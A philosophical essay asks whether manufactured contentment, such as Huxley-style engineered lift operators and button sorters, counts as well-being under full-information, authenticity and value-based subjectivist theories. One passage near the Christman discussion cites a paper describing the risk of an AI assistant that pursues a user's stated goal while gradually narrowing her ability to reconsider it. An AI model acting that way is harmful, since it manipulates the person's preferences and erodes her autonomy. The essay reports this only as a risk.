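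Richard Brandt proposed a test for whether a desire is rational, which other philosophers borrowed for theories of well-being. He thought desires were largely learned. In what he called *cognitive psychotherapy*, a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they bear on the desire, without being praised, shamed or bribed. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment or result from it. Hawkins (2008) explains in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* that Brandt counted only what the science of the person's own day accepts and what publicly accessible evidence supports, so the test does not require omniscience.

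Griffin saw a difficulty in counting whatever an improved version of a person would want as good for that person. If he had trained his palate, he might long for caviar, but he hasn't, so giving him some now would not benefit him. Peter Railton's version avoids this by having the improved self give advice. On this view, what is good for Griffin is what he would want his actual self to want, in his actual position, if he had complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and made no errors of reasoning. This adviser may love caviar without wanting the actual Griffin to want it.

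### The lift operator

In the fourth chapter of *Brave New World*, a low-caste Epsilon-Minus operates a lift. When it reaches the top he cries "Roof!" in rapture, but when a loudspeaker orders him down he sinks back into a stupor. Suppose an improved hatchery produces an operator, Joss, whose brain is just as stunted but who never falls into the stupor. He loves the buttons, the passengers and above all the roof, and he wants no other work.

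Suppose we first tell Joss only facts, in words he can follow: other people fly helicopters and read books, and the technicians made him like lifts because the state needed lift operators. He may find this mildly interesting, but it doesn't contradict anything he believed about lifts, and he goes on liking them.

Hawkins makes the same point about the housewife in Sen's examples. Suppose she has grown up believing that women should serve their husbands, and now learns about healthier and happier lives elsewhere. If her commitment rested entirely on a false belief, such as that women are less intelligent than men, she would lose it on learning the truth. But not all of people's values rest on factual beliefs. She might see clearly that a wife's duties rule out a more pleasant life, and conclude that she must do without it.

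Facts would help some people more than they would help Joss. Hawkins discusses Celie, the heroine of Alice Walker's novel *The Color Purple*, whose husband beats her and keeps telling her that she is stupid. Celie knows that some women leave such husbands, but she badly underestimates what she could do on her own, and full information would include the truth about her talents. Hawkins suspects that Celie could learn all this and still not value her options as she should. Joss is worse placed because he doesn't underestimate himself. The technicians made his low expectations true, and he really couldn't fly a helicopter.

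Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy can change desires that don't rest on beliefs. If one of Huxley's shock-conditioned Deltas repeatedly pictured books, together with the fact that they don't hurt anyone, her horror might fade as a dog's fear of a bell fades when no pain follows. But no such fact would weaken Joss's love of the roof, which is as sunny as he expects. So the therapy works best against conditioned fears and worst against conditioned pleasures that remain available, and a competent planner would choose to instill those pleasures. If the hatchery instilled a liking so early that no therapy could shift it, the liking counts as rational by Brandt's definition.

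Don Loeb, a critic of full-information theories, thinks limiting full information to the science of a person's day makes that person's good depend implausibly on the date. In Huxley's *Brave New World*, it would also depend on the Controller, who decides which scientific papers anyone may publish.

Sidgwick's emotional forecast seems to require that Joss also know from the inside what other lives are like, including how it feels to follow a proof or finish a novel. But he can't know how following a proof feels without following one, and his brain isn't capable of that. The theorist therefore has to imagine a Joss with the mind that the technicians prevented him from developing. This Joss would probably be bored with lifts. In *Brave New World*, the Controller says that an Alpha would go mad if he had to do an Epsilon's work. The engineered desire finally fails a test, but only in someone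 who isn't much like the original Joss.

Connie Rosati argues that this gap undermines the adviser's authority. She accepts the resonance constraint, and points out that a person may care neither about the things an ideal adviser cares about nor about what the adviser wants. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, illustrates the worry with a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must empathise with the friends to know how this feels to them. If she lacks empathy herself, the adviser's wishes may move her no more than a chocolate-hater is moved by hearing that an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like her to order the chocolate pie. Joss may be just as unmoved by the enlarged Joss's passion for novels.

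Railton has an answer, since his adviser considers Joss as he is and doesn't recommend novels for their own sake. Knowing that Joss would be terrified in a helicopter and lost in a library, the adviser will probably tell him to stay with the lift and ask for longer stops at the roof. This advice is kind and sensible, but it means that Joss's manufactured desire passes the test, because the adviser would want him to keep it.

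If a surgeon could repair Joss's brain, the adviser might urge him to have the operation. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, offers a way to defend that advice even if Joss has no interest in surgery. She distinguishes goods a person already has from goods the person could come to have. A person must respond positively in some way to goods of the first kind, in line with the resonance constraint. But a choice is good if it leads towards a better continuation of the person's life, and people may not see its value, especially if they would have to change a great deal first. So Joss's indifference to surgery doesn't show that it would do him no good.

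We still need a way to tell which continuation is better. If we judge by satisfied desires, the lift could count as better, because the repaired Joss might turn out like Ruth, with ambitions he can only partly fulfil. An adviser who used this measure might even favour manufacturing contentment, and want Ruth to want porridge. As the philosopher Alexander Dietz has pointed out, idealising also does not make a theory give priority to the desires people already have, because new desires can be as well informed as old ones.

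### Can anyone know all these lives?

Even if the adviser's authority were secure, he would still have to know what each possible life is like, and Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this makes the approach "unworkable". Descriptions aren't enough, because some things about a life can be learned only by living it. If the adviser lived the lives one after another, he would begin Joss's life with memories of concerts and love affairs, and the roof would not thrill him as it thrills someone who has known little else. He could avoid this by forgetting each life before starting the next and recovering all his memories at the end. But his perspective would have changed from stage to stage, so he might have ranked the same lives differently at different times.

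Rosati doubts that one mind could appreciate all these lives even with perfect memory. Unlike choosing between two flavours of ice cream, choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of resolute obtuseness changes one's tastes, because it means cultivating certain sensibilities or suppressing them. In Norlin's summary, an adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so chameleon-like that they had no independent personality left from which to prefer either.

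The result may also depend on how the adviser learns the facts. David Velleman objected to Brandt that the same facts can be presented in many ways, in words or images, as comedy or tragedy, and that each way may move a person differently. An accurate film of an Alpha's career could dwell on its discoveries or on its committee meetings. Loeb adds that a person would need several lifetimes to learn enough, and that the verdict might change with each new piece of information.

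The forum post *Against utilitarianism*, in which the writer Gwern surveys this debate, replies that Sobel asks too much by requiring an adviser who never makes a mistake, which no ethical theory could supply. It describes two defences of more modest advisers. Stephen Campbell has the adviser compare lives two at a time and use points to settle ties, so that the ranking is accurate without being perfectly precise, as our rankings of ice cream are. Anton Tupa argues that an adviser can assess a life without taking up its point of view, because he doubts that knowing what something is like matters much to evaluating it.

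These replies are reasonable, though Tupa's makes an ideal adviser less likely to screen out Joss's desire. Vivid experience seemed likely to change Joss's mind. If an adviser doesn't need it, he can judge Joss's life from a list of facts, and Joss's liking for lifts has already survived such a list.

A reader of the post suggests that when some well-informed versions of a person prefer one life and others prefer another, the lives may be incomparable. If so, the planner could not claim that Joss's life is better than Ruth's, nor could a critic claim that it is worse.

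Norlin notes that Rosati shows only that an ideal adviser is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. Norlin also thinks Rosati could accept a more modest theory, on which "full information" means everything the person is capable of knowing. This works well for most people. Agnes, for instance, could find out that her parish chronicle is a hoax, so we can reasonably ask what she would want if she did. In Joss's case, though, the technicians have fixed how much he is capable of knowing, and the less oxygen they allow an embryo, the less information its desires will have to withstand.

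A fully informed adviser may still lack goodwill. The improved self might find the actual one pathetic and, in a line Heathwood imagines for Griffin's adviser, think "If I'm ever that ignorant and uncultivated, then shoot me." An Alpha might feel that way about operating a lift. Richard Arneson considers stipulating that the adviser's only aim is the person's well-being. But then, as Heathwood says, the theory is that what is good for Joss is what someone who wants what is good for Joss would want for him, which is circular.

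### Designing desires that pass

Suppose a successor to the planners in Huxley's *Brave New World* has read Brandt and Railton and wants everyone in the hatchery to live well by the two philosophers' standards.

An engineer who wanted the desires she creates to survive full information would drop the whispered lessons about Alphas, which a look at an Alpha's timetable might refute. She would instil likings that don't depend on beliefs instead, and she would not bother with fears. To make the desires survive vivid experience of other lives, she would shape people's temperaments. She could build Lena, a lift operator with a first-rate brain who finds long projects tedious and decisions nerve-racking but is delighted by brief encounters with strangers. Lena can understand every life on offer. She could spend a year as a physicist, know exactly what it is like, and go back to her lift with relief.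 Her ideal adviser has the same temperament and would want her to go back.

The planner can do this because an ideal adviser is the person with added information. The adviser's reaction to that information depends on dispositions the person already had, so a planner who controls those dispositions largely controls the advice. If the theorist removes them, it isn't clear what makes the adviser Lena's rather than someone else's.

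The planner could fail, because a mind that can understand every human life may react in ways nobody foresaw, and the more information it has, the harder its reactions are to predict. It is much easier to limit the mind, as Huxley's technicians do. So a demanding test might catch many actual attempts to engineer people. But whether it did would depend on the planner's skill, and critics of subjectivism don't usually think that Lena's life gets better as her designers become more competent.

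Full information would undo a planner's work if all minds, whatever their starting point, came to want the same things once they knew enough. There is little reason to expect this. People who know both city and country life well still disagree about where to live. And if fully informed minds did converge on friendship and knowledge and away from lifts, the obvious explanation would be that friendship and knowledge are worth wanting, which a subjectivist cannot say.

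An ideal-desire theorist can reply that everyone's adviser inherits a temperament the person didn't choose, and that Ruth would perhaps have been a contented lift operator if she had been born with Lena's. Information is supposed to correct mistakes, and Lena isn't making one. This is a fair reply, but if we accept it, full information can rule out manufactured contentment only where the contentment depends on ignorance or error.

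### Why trust the improved self?

Someone who wants to exclude Joss must therefore strengthen the idealisation and give a reason to trust the result. The obvious reason is that idealised desires track what is good more accurately but, as David Enoch argued in 2005, subjectivists can't use it. We check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, so a flat battery would make it misleading. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter, since whatever the watch showed would be correct. An objectivist can correct our desires for the same reason we check the battery. But subjectivists think our attitudes make things good for us, so it is puzzling that they should want to correct them.

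Sobel attacked the ideal adviser but later defended idealisation against Enoch. He argues, roughly, that a person who misunderstands the object of an attitude doesn't have a favourable attitude towards the thing itself. The pie-lover with the undiscovered cherry allergy wants a treat and would get a rash. Telling him about the allergy lets us find out how he feels about the pie actually in front of him, without assuming that anything is good independently of how he feels.

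This seems right, and it is a reason a subjectivist can accept. But it justifies less than the critic of manufactured contentment needs. Joss has worked the lift for years, and no Alpha knows better what it is like. His attitude already has the right object. If he prefers lifts to helicopters, he may misunderstand helicopters, which makes a case for showing him one. The case for giving him a new brain is much weaker, because that would change his capacities and tastes as well as his grasp of the options. Accuracy can't explain why the new tastes should settle what is good for a man who doesn't have them.

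John Stuart Mill thought that people who know both sorts of pleasure are the best judges of which is better, and they would presumably reject the lift. But an Alpha who has never felt Joss's rapture at the roof may not know both sorts, and may be as poor a judge of Joss's pleasures as Joss is of his.

Rosati chooses the conditions differently. Her *two-tier internalism* holds that something is good for a person only if she would care about it, for her actual self, under suitably improved conditions. She must also be someone who, when calm and reasonably well informed, would care about what she would want under those conditions. This answers the worry about alien advisers by giving her a say in which improved self to trust, but it relies heavily on her ordinary attitudes, which a planner can shape. When Joss is calm and as well informed as he can be, he probably doesn't care what a cleverer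 Joss would want for him, and the hatchery could easily ensure that he doesn't.

Rosati objects that full-information theories identify people with their current motives, and so neglect their ideals about what kind of person to become. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that these ideals are among a person's motives. This reply works better for people like Ruth, whose adviser could then appeal to her wish to be braver in telling her to take on a frightening commission. But Joss has no wish to be any different, so his adviser could not make that kind of appeal.

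Rosati objects that manufactured desires fit the person to the good instead of the good to the person. This objection may cover more cases, but it applies most clearly to people who had a character before someone changed it. A planner who made Ruth love porridge would have ignored what suited her. But fit is a relation between two things, and once Joss exists, the lift suits him perfectly. To deny this, Rosati would need an account of what Joss is like apart from the capacities and tastes the hatchery gave him.

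There is such an account for Joss, because the technicians damaged a normal embryo. We can ask what he would have wanted if they had left it alone, and there is some reason to let that Joss speak for him, since the mind he would have had was in a sense his own. A subjectivist could perhaps accept this, but the account works by imagining the injury undone and has little to do with information. It doesn't help with Lena, who has an excellent brain, or with Ivo, whose planner made him from the beginning to love pegs, because neither has an undamaged version to consult.

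## Can autonomy or authenticity conditions rule out engineered satisfaction?

An endorsement theorist doesn't need an ideal adviser, because on this view a person's well-being depends on her own favourable judgment of her life. In its plainest form, the theory sets no conditions on how she came to that judgment. Suppose Ruth and Mab rate their lives from 0 to 10, and these ratings are their well-being. Ruth measures her life against the concert halls she hoped to build and gives it a 6. The hatchery gave Mab standards that a day of pressing lids onto jars fully meets, so she gives her life a 10. With Ruth's standards, Mab might have given the same life a 2. A planner can therefore move someone from near the bottom of the scale to the top by lowering her standards, which is much easier than improving her life.

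Michael Plant, the philosopher who wrote the Happier Lives Institute essay on life satisfaction, thinks people could engineer their own satisfaction without a planner. If each of us is the authority on how our own life is going, anyone can have the best possible life by deciding that they already have it. He calls this *automaximisation*. It would make most social policy look roundabout, since a government could encourage people to rate their lives more highly instead of trying to make them richer. Requiring the judgment to be logical and well informed doesn't solve the problem, since Plant points out that someone could be perfectly satisfied because of a true but irrelevant fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

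He probably can't have done so, because people can't come to think their lives excellent just by deciding to, any more than they can decide to believe that it is raining. L. W. Sumner, the theory's leading defender, also requires more than a judgment. As Hawkins explains, satisfaction for Sumner has a cognitive side, judging that one's life meets one's own standards, and an affective side, finding that life rewarding. Nobody can feel fulfilled by a fact about Paris at will. But a planner could create someone who really was fulfilled by that fact, so the objection from automaximisation is more serious when one person does the maximising for another.

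### Sumner's two conditions

Sumner holds that satisfaction amounts to welfare only when it is authentic, which requires the person to be informed and autonomous. Petersen, in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, illustrates the need for information with a businessman who believes at the end of his life that his family loves him and his firm is thriving. In fact his wife is unfaithful, his children are nice to him so that they can borrow the car, and his partner is embezzling the firm's money. For Sumner, how well this man's life went depends on what he would say if he knew the truth. He might call his life a farce or say that it was a great life anyway, and Sumner would accept either answer. On this view, a person is informed enough when nothing more they could learn would change their verdict.

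Mab meets this condition. She has no false beliefs about jars, and learning about concert halls won't make her think less of her days. But Sumner added the autonomy condition for people whom information would not help. He was thinking of Sen's exhausted labourers and dominated housewives, and he suspected that indoctrination or exploitation had lowered the standards by which they judged their lives. He objects that "they have never had the opportunity to form their own values at all", not that their values are objectively mistaken, which a subjectivist could hardly claim. Petersen takes the autonomy condition to require that a person's satisfaction not result from such things as coercion, indoctrination or exploitation.

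Sumner's phrase fits Ivo even better than it fits the housewife. Taken literally, it implies that Ivo's delight in his pegs does him no good, which is the result critics of manufactured contentment want. But nobody forms their values from nothing, and Hawkins notes that Sumner doesn't treat every value a person gets from others as alien. Sumner therefore needs a way to tell a hatchery from a good upbringing. He doesn't commit to one account of autonomy, but he thinks the philosopher John Christman's is the most promising.

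### Would the person have resisted?

Christman lets the person decide whether her desires are her own. In the 1991 version of his test, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended. Her lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. The test suits Sumner because it doesn't require him to judge which values are good.

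In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman later put more weight on how a person would feel about the trait itself if she knew how she had acquired it. Suppose a revolutionary discovers that she is devoted to her cause only because kidnappers once tortured her, which she had forgotten. If she would then disown the cause, she is not autonomous in serving it. But she need not approve of the process, just as people may think their parents were too strict and still be content with how they turned out. A person fails the test only if she is alienated from the trait, meaning that she feels it as an outside constraint and wants to be rid of it.

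Some people do react as Sumner hopes. Hawkins describes Shakuntala, a character in Deepa Mehta's film *Water*, which is set among Hindu widows in the 1930s. By custom, the widows must live in poverty in a separate home and beg for food. A young man tells Shakuntala that families invented these rules to save the expense of feeding widows, and that the rules reflect no deep religious insight. This shocks her, but by the end of the film she is willing to ask him to help a seven-year-old widow escape.

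Other people would not resist even if they saw exactly what was happening. Hawkins imagines an early life for Sen's dominated housewife. Her loving parents send her to a school that teaches female subservience every day and severely punishes girls who think for themselves, and they forbid her to talk to neighbours with different views. She trusts her parents and teachers, so it doesn't occur to her to object. Christman assumes that a child who has not yet absorbed bad values will resist them because nothing stops her. Hawkins replies that she also has nothing to base resistance on. We think one-sided teaching is worth resisting because we already value open inquiry, and this girl has never learned to.

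### Celie and the horizon problem

Hawkins calls the general difficulty the *horizon problem*. Many people can't see their own lives as they are, and subjective theories have to correct for this without overruling them. Celie, the abused wife in *The Color Purple*, desperately wants the beatings to stop, so she is not content. But she probably rates her life much higher than readers do, because she thinks it is about what someone like her can expect.

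Celie thinks that she in particular is worthless, rather than sharing the housewife's general belief that women should obey. So she could admit that other women lead happier lives without concluding that such a life would be better for *her*. She could know the truth about her talents and still think herself worthless, because feelings of worthlessness often survive good evidence against them. Hawkins mentions highly talented people who spend years in therapy trying to recover their self-esteem.

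Christman's test might still work for Celie. If she had understood early on that her husband's abuse was producing her low opinion of herself, she might have fought it. Hawkins therefore turns to Quoyle, the awkward hero of Annie Proulx's novel *The Shipping News*, whose wife steals from him and disappears for weeks with other men. Quoyle's family abused him in the novel, but Hawkins leaves out the explicit abuse and supposes instead that he was born unusually sensitive to rejection, into a family that admires handsome, assertive men. He adopts their ideal to avoid disapproval, can't live up to it, and comes to despise himself. His self-contempt is hard to call inauthentic, because nobody has indoctrinated him and it arises partly from his own nature, but it still makes him a terrible judge of what is good for him.

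A subjectivist could add a requirement of healthy self-esteem, meaning neither too little nor too much. But Hawkins thinks we decide how much is healthy largely by whether we approve of the choices people make with it. The theorist would then be relying on their own view of a good choice instead of Quoyle's, which is in tension with the authority that subjectivists give to the individual. The requirement also wouldn't rule out engineered satisfaction, because a planner could give Mab as much self-esteem as the theory requires.

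Hawkins suggests that subjectivists keep only half of their commitment to that authority. They should still deny that a life is good for someone who can't appreciate it while living it. But they should stop assuming that people in bad lives can always recognise them as bad. The housewife would appreciate a healthier, freer life if she lived it with the values that go with it, even though she can't see its appeal now.

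This is a sensible answer for the housewife, who is hungry, exhausted and often sad. Hawkins says her case moves us because her values prevent her from appreciating how bad acute suffering is. But Mab isn't suffering. She would appreciate Ruth's life if she had Ruth's values, but Ruth would appreciate Mab's life just as much if she had Mab's values, so this comparison doesn't tell us which life is better.

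### People with no earlier self

Christman's original test is whether the person would have resisted the desire as it developed. Ivo did not exist before he loved pegs, so nobody could have attended to the process or resisted it. If we say he fails because nobody was there to consent, then everyone fails with respect to their inborn temperament. If we say he passes because nobody resisted, then the test does not exclude any desire that a planner instills early enough.

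The later test does give an answer, since Ivo can reflect now. He knows how he came to exist and is glad of it. Lena, the clever lift operator, could read the hatchery's files on her temperament and conclude that the staff did a good job. A planner who expected people to reflect on their origins would also make them like those origins.

Christman has a better defence against such planners. He says that a person's reflection must not result from distorting factors that guarantee a particular verdict, such as drugs, intimidation or an education that leaves little chance to raise questions. This excludes Huxley's castes, whose rulers keep history from them and whisper lessons to them in their sleep. It may not exclude Ivo, even though his planner arranged his approval, because a guaranteed verdict isn't always a distorted one. Predictably, parents who learn that hormones helped to make them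 love their newborn hardly ever disown the love. Drugs and intimidation are objectionable because they stop people from thinking, whereas Lena thinks as well as anyone. Christman could count a verdict as distorted whenever somebody intended it, but then the test would no longer depend on what Lena herself would disown, and Sumner wanted the test because it did.

One could also require that people be able to change their minds. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) contrasts satisfying a preference that an AI system has induced with flourishing through commitments that people endorse on reflection and can revise. It describes the risk of an AI assistant that pursues a person's stated goal while gradually narrowing her ability to reconsider it. That risk is a good reason to object to contentment that no thought or experience could disturb. But a planner could leave Lena free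 to reconsider her job every morning and rely on her temperament to bring her back to it.

Bognar (2010), in *Authentic Happiness*, argues that Sumner's account of authenticity leads him to an extreme form of subjectivism. Cases like Lena's make this charge plausible, because each safeguard depends on her own attitudes, which her designers chose. Badhwar, in *Happiness*, objects that Sumner's view allows "even paradigmatically inauthentic people" to count as authentic, and proposes an objective standard of authenticity instead.

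Badhwar defends such a standard in *Objectivity and Subjectivity in Theories of Well-being*. She defines well-being as happiness in a worthwhile life, and she thinks a worthwhile life requires a disposition to think for oneself about important matters, seek the truth about them, and live accordingly. On her view, people need these traits whether or not they value them. Joss, the lift operator with the stunted brain, may be happy, but he lacks the abilities that well-being requires. Lena is harder to rule out because she thinks for herself, has looked closely at other lives, and has chosen one that suits her. Badhwar doesn't require intellectual or cultural achievement, so Lena seems to have an excellent life unless something is wrong with her values themselves.

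Sumner's own treatment of people like Joss is stranger, because he applies the conditions of authenticity only to those capable of meeting them. For babies and animals, it is enough that they enjoy their lives. This avoids Plant's objection to pure life-satisfaction theories, which seem to imply that setting fire to a dog doesn't make its life go worse, since dogs can't judge their lives as a whole. But it also lets a planner get around the autonomy condition by doing more damage. If the technicians damage an embryo until the adult can't reflect on his values at all, his contentment counts as welfare, as a baby's does. If they give another embryo a little more oxygen, so that the adult can just about reflect, his equally happy life may be worth nothing because somebody indoctrinated him.

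### Haybron's appeal to a person's nature

Daniel Haybron gives the individual's judgment less authority. His *Happiness, the Self and Human Flourishing* (2008) holds that well-being consists in fulfilling one's nature, and that authentic happiness is part of this. By happiness he means an emotional condition made up of moods and tendencies to have them. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' account of his book *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* describes Claudia, an attorney who prefers her wealth and status to a calmer and happier life. Haybron stipulates that no amount of reflection would change her mind. He thinks she is worse off as she is, because the life she has chosen doesn't suit her emotional nature.

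Haybron borrows the idea of authentic happiness from Sumner but argues that it fits badly with Sumner's subjectivism. To ask whether a response is really the person's own, we need an account of what the person is like that doesn't just repeat her opinions. Haybron offers such an account and accepts that it makes his theory objective.

It does exclude some manufactured contentment. Suppose planners taught people to value factory work but left their temperaments alone. The workers might judge their lives excellent and still be unhappy in ways they hadn't noticed. Haybron's example of hidden unhappiness is Tom, a recently divorced man who is cheerful for most of a holiday with an old friend but twice bursts into tears for no apparent reason. Huxley's castes seem similar to Tom, since they regularly need *soma*.

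Mab and Lena don't, because their designers shaped their temperaments as well as their opinions. Their work suits them, and by Haybron's standard it fulfils them. To deny this, he would have to appeal to something beyond the individual's nature, and at one point he does. He says a genuinely fulfilled person must function properly and lead a life "with all the richness of an ordinary human life". Ivo's life lacks that richness. But the reviewer objects that Haybron set out to describe the fulfilment of each individual self and is now relying on an idea of the normal, healthy human being. This reintroduces *perfectionism*, the view that people fare better the more fully they develop their human capacities, which Haybron rejects.

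The reviewer raises a further puzzle about people who are depressed by nature. They may be unhappy precisely because they live in ways that suit their nature, and they may have to change it to become happy. If changing a gloomy nature can benefit someone, then a person's nature is not a fixed standard for what is good for them. It is then hard to say why a planner who gives someone a cheerful nature from the start benefits them any less.

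### Part of welfare, or a check on what people say?

Sumner's conditions might be part of what welfare is, so that satisfaction that doesn't meet them does a person no good, or they might only tell us when to trust what people say about their lives. Sumner intends them as part of welfare, but much of his argument for them is about when to trust what people say. For instance, he says that when someone's endorsement of her life is based on a misunderstanding of her circumstances, it is unclear whether she is endorsing her life as it really is.

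Petersen shows how odd it is to make Sumner's information and autonomy conditions part of welfare. In Petersen's example, a man points what turns out to be a toy gun at your head, says he will shoot when he reaches ten, counts to ten and walks away. Your terror depended on a false belief, so Petersen argues that on Sumner's theory we can't say you were badly off at that moment. The same reasoning about autonomy would imply that a Delta's terror of books isn't bad for her, because technicians instilled it. Sumner could apply his conditions only to happiness, but he would then have to explain why manufactured misery counts in full when manufactured joy doesn't count at all.

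Petersen's other case concerns two dying men. You like neither of them and have time to visit only one. One would be very happy because he would wrongly think you were fond of him. The other knows how you feel and would be slightly pleased. Sumner is a welfarist, so if the deceived man's happiness isn't welfare, Sumner has to ignore it, along with Ivo's delight in his pegs. He could admit that happiness matters morally even when it isn't welfare, but then he would no longer be a welfarist. Or he could say that inauthentic happiness adds to welfare, though less than authentic happiness does. Authenticity would then not be a necessary condition, and comparisons between lives would depend on the size of the discount. Mab's 10 would have to lose more than two-fifths of its value to fall below Ruth's 6, and it is hard to see what could settle whether it does.

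A subjectivist has a good reason to treat information as part of welfare. The businessman is satisfied with having a loving family, but he doesn't have one, so he lacks something he himself cares about. The autonomy condition has no such support in Ivo's case. He is satisfied with tending pegs in a windy field, and he really is tending them. If he cares where his love of pegs came from, he knows the answer and is happy with it. An objectivist can still hold that its origin makes his life worse, but a subjectivist can't, because that would make his good depend on something he doesn't care about and wouldn't care about if he knew everything.

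Autonomy is much easier to defend as a check on what people say about their own satisfaction. A housewife whose teachers punished independent thinking may have learned to call herself content, so we have reason to look for hunger, sadness or abandoned hopes that her answer leaves out. We are usually right to suspect this of oppressed people, and we would be right to suspect it of Ivo if we met him without knowing his story. But we do know his story, so we know that his answers leave nothing out.

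Suppose two Mabs work side by side. A state designed one because it needed people to seal jars, and a kind couple designed the other because they thought she would be happy. Both know their own history, neither minds it, and they are otherwise exactly alike. We may think much worse of the state than of the couple. But if the state's Mab has a worse life than her neighbour, nothing she does, feels or wants explains the difference.

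## Do theories based on stable values do better than theories based on desires?

Value theorists think the trouble is that other subjectivists count attitudes that are too easy to produce, so they don't need to know why anyone made Mab. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, argues that it is much harder to change what one really cares about than to pick up easier desires or lower one's standards. If well-being depends on what people really care about, there may be no easy way to produce it.

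### What valuing adds to wanting

People can very intensely desire things that hardly matter to them. Someone waiting in a restaurant for the ketchup may briefly want it more intensely than she has wanted anything all week. If satisfied desires benefit people in proportion to their intensity, getting the ketchup is one of the best things to happen to her that week. Raibley thinks this is absurd, and he thinks the same about satisfying an angry driver's urge to take revenge on other motorists or a compulsive urge to wash one's hands.

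For Raibley, valuing something means having a favourable attitude towards it, such as desire, enjoyment or love, and stably identifying with that attitude. People identify with an attitude when it doesn't feel alien to them, they approve of it without inner conflict, and they treat it as justifying what they do. A smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes doesn't value them. People must also have a fair idea of what the thing is, so an attachment that depends mainly on false beliefs doesn't count. But they needn't think it objectively worthwhile. Someone can value finishing a marathon without having any opinion about whether marathons matter, so Raibley can't disqualify a value because its object is silly.

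Tiberius puts more weight on planning and on standards of success. She told the University of Minnesota Alumni Association that one person might fulfil the value of music by playing an instrument at a high level and another by appreciating other people's performances. The player might be wise to adopt a different standard if she could no longer play that well. Tiberius also does not think a person should fulfil one value as far as possible at the expense of the rest. Her example is Bob, who values both his work and his family. Each gets in the way of the other, but he would probably do worse overall if he gave up either.

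For Tiberius, values can be more or less appropriate for a person. Appropriate values must suit the person's emotions, fit together and survive the person's reflection. A woman with anorexia may care about thinness more than anything, but thinness conflicts with her health and eventually with staying alive, which she needs to do to fulfil any value.

Raibley's version also requires activity. If a man merely hopes that loggers will leave the Brazilian rainforest alone, he gains nothing when they do, because he didn't contribute. People flourish when they realise their values through their own efforts and are firmly disposed to keep doing so. Health, good spirits and fallback plans support that disposition, so Raibley counts them as parts of well-being and not just as means to it.

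According to Kelley's *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments against Judgment Subjectivism* (2021), Dorsey thinks a person values something to the extent that she would believe, under the proper conditions, that it is good for her in itself. The main condition is that her evaluative beliefs be coherent. Christopher Frugé, reviewing Dorsey's *A Theory of Prudence* (2021), explains why Dorsey prefers beliefs to desires. Burnt-out people can value things they no longer want, as Agnes may value teaching in February when she no longer wants to do it. Addicts can want things they don't value. Even a desire about which desires to have can conflict with what a person values.

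Frugé replies that beliefs raise the same problems. A woman in a repressive community may believe obedience is good for her without valuing it, and someone with little self-knowledge may value something without believing it is good for her. But Dorsey's approach has an advantage over the ideal-desire theory. He idealises people's beliefs to find out what they already value, not to replace their values with better ones, so he can answer Enoch's question about why a subjectivist would want to correct anyone's attitudes.

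### Which engineered people the theories exclude

On these theories, Parfit's addict gains nothing from his injections, because he doesn't identify with the craving. Ruth would likewise gain nothing from eating porridge if someone gave her a craving for it and she thought the craving a nuisance. Raibley also imagines a woman who finds the idea of drug-induced ecstasy repugnant but is tricked into a lifetime of it. A hedonist has to say her life goes fantastically well. Raibley thinks the pleasure may even harm her, because it leaves her unable to care about anything else.

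Value theories also deal well with the machines that adjust people's desires to the facts. The attitudes of Forrester's patients change too often to guide a plan, so they aren't stable values. Zinke's user can do nothing about the number of fish in the Amazon, so on Raibley's view she doesn't benefit if that number is even. A value theorist, unlike a simple desire theorist, can reach both verdicts without asking who produced the attitude or whether its object is worth wanting.

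But Raibley concedes in a footnote that a more thorough drug could make you want a daily dose, regard that desire as part of who you are and want to be, and treat it as a reason to act. His theory implies that the doses could then benefit you. He thinks every subjective theorist has to accept something similar, because whichever favourable attitude the theory counts, a drug could in principle make you take that attitude to further doses.

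This also weakens his point that values are hard to manipulate. Ruth would find it hard to stop caring about architecture because her love of it is tied to her friendships, habits and memories. Someone who designs a new person has no such ties to undo. If the designer gives that person values that support one another, those values will be as hard to change as Ruth's.

### A town of button sorters

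Suppose planners design ten thousand people to live in one town. One of them, Nell, sorts buttons by colour, size and number of holes, and on Saturdays she and her neighbours show one another their finished trays. She values accurate sorting, patience, her neighbours' company and the Saturday show. Sorting well takes patience, the trays give the neighbours something to talk about, and there are always more buttons to sort. Nell once put two shades of grey in the same tray and was ashamed for days, so she knows what failure is like, but she seldom fails.

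On Tiberius's theory, these are clearly values, because Nell plans her week around them, has the emotions that go with them, and thinks of them when she considers how her life is going. They have standards she can fall short of, though the planners put those standards within her reach. They suit her temperament, she endorses them on reflection, and she can fulfil them all together. A critic who has to argue from Nell's own values therefore has no basis for criticism. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reviewer notes that on Tiberius's theory even a grass counter or a slave could fare well under certain conditions. Nell meets those conditions more fully than most real people do.

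It is less clear whether Tiberius must rank Nell above Ruth. Tiberius thinks the best life for a person is the one with the most value fulfilment, given that person's personality and environment. Nell is close to her best life and Ruth isn't. But Tiberius also thinks value fulfilment comes in units too large for fine comparisons, so one person may have several roughly equal best lives. She therefore doesn't need anything like the exact scores the desire theorist gives Odo and Ruth. This makes the result less embarrassing, but it also makes it harder for her to say that Ruth is the better off of the two.

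Nell also meets Raibley's basic requirements. She identifies with her love of sorting and tries to keep it alive, which for Raibley makes it one of her "ownmost" values. She realises it by her own work. She is healthy and cheerful, and if her eyesight fails she can sort by touch, so her success doesn't depend on luck. In his 2013 paper, though, Raibley adds that a flourishing agent's values must respond to evidence about the world and about her own emotional nature. They should not come "popping into existence without rhyme or reason". Someone might object that Nell's values came into existence in just this way when the planners chose them.

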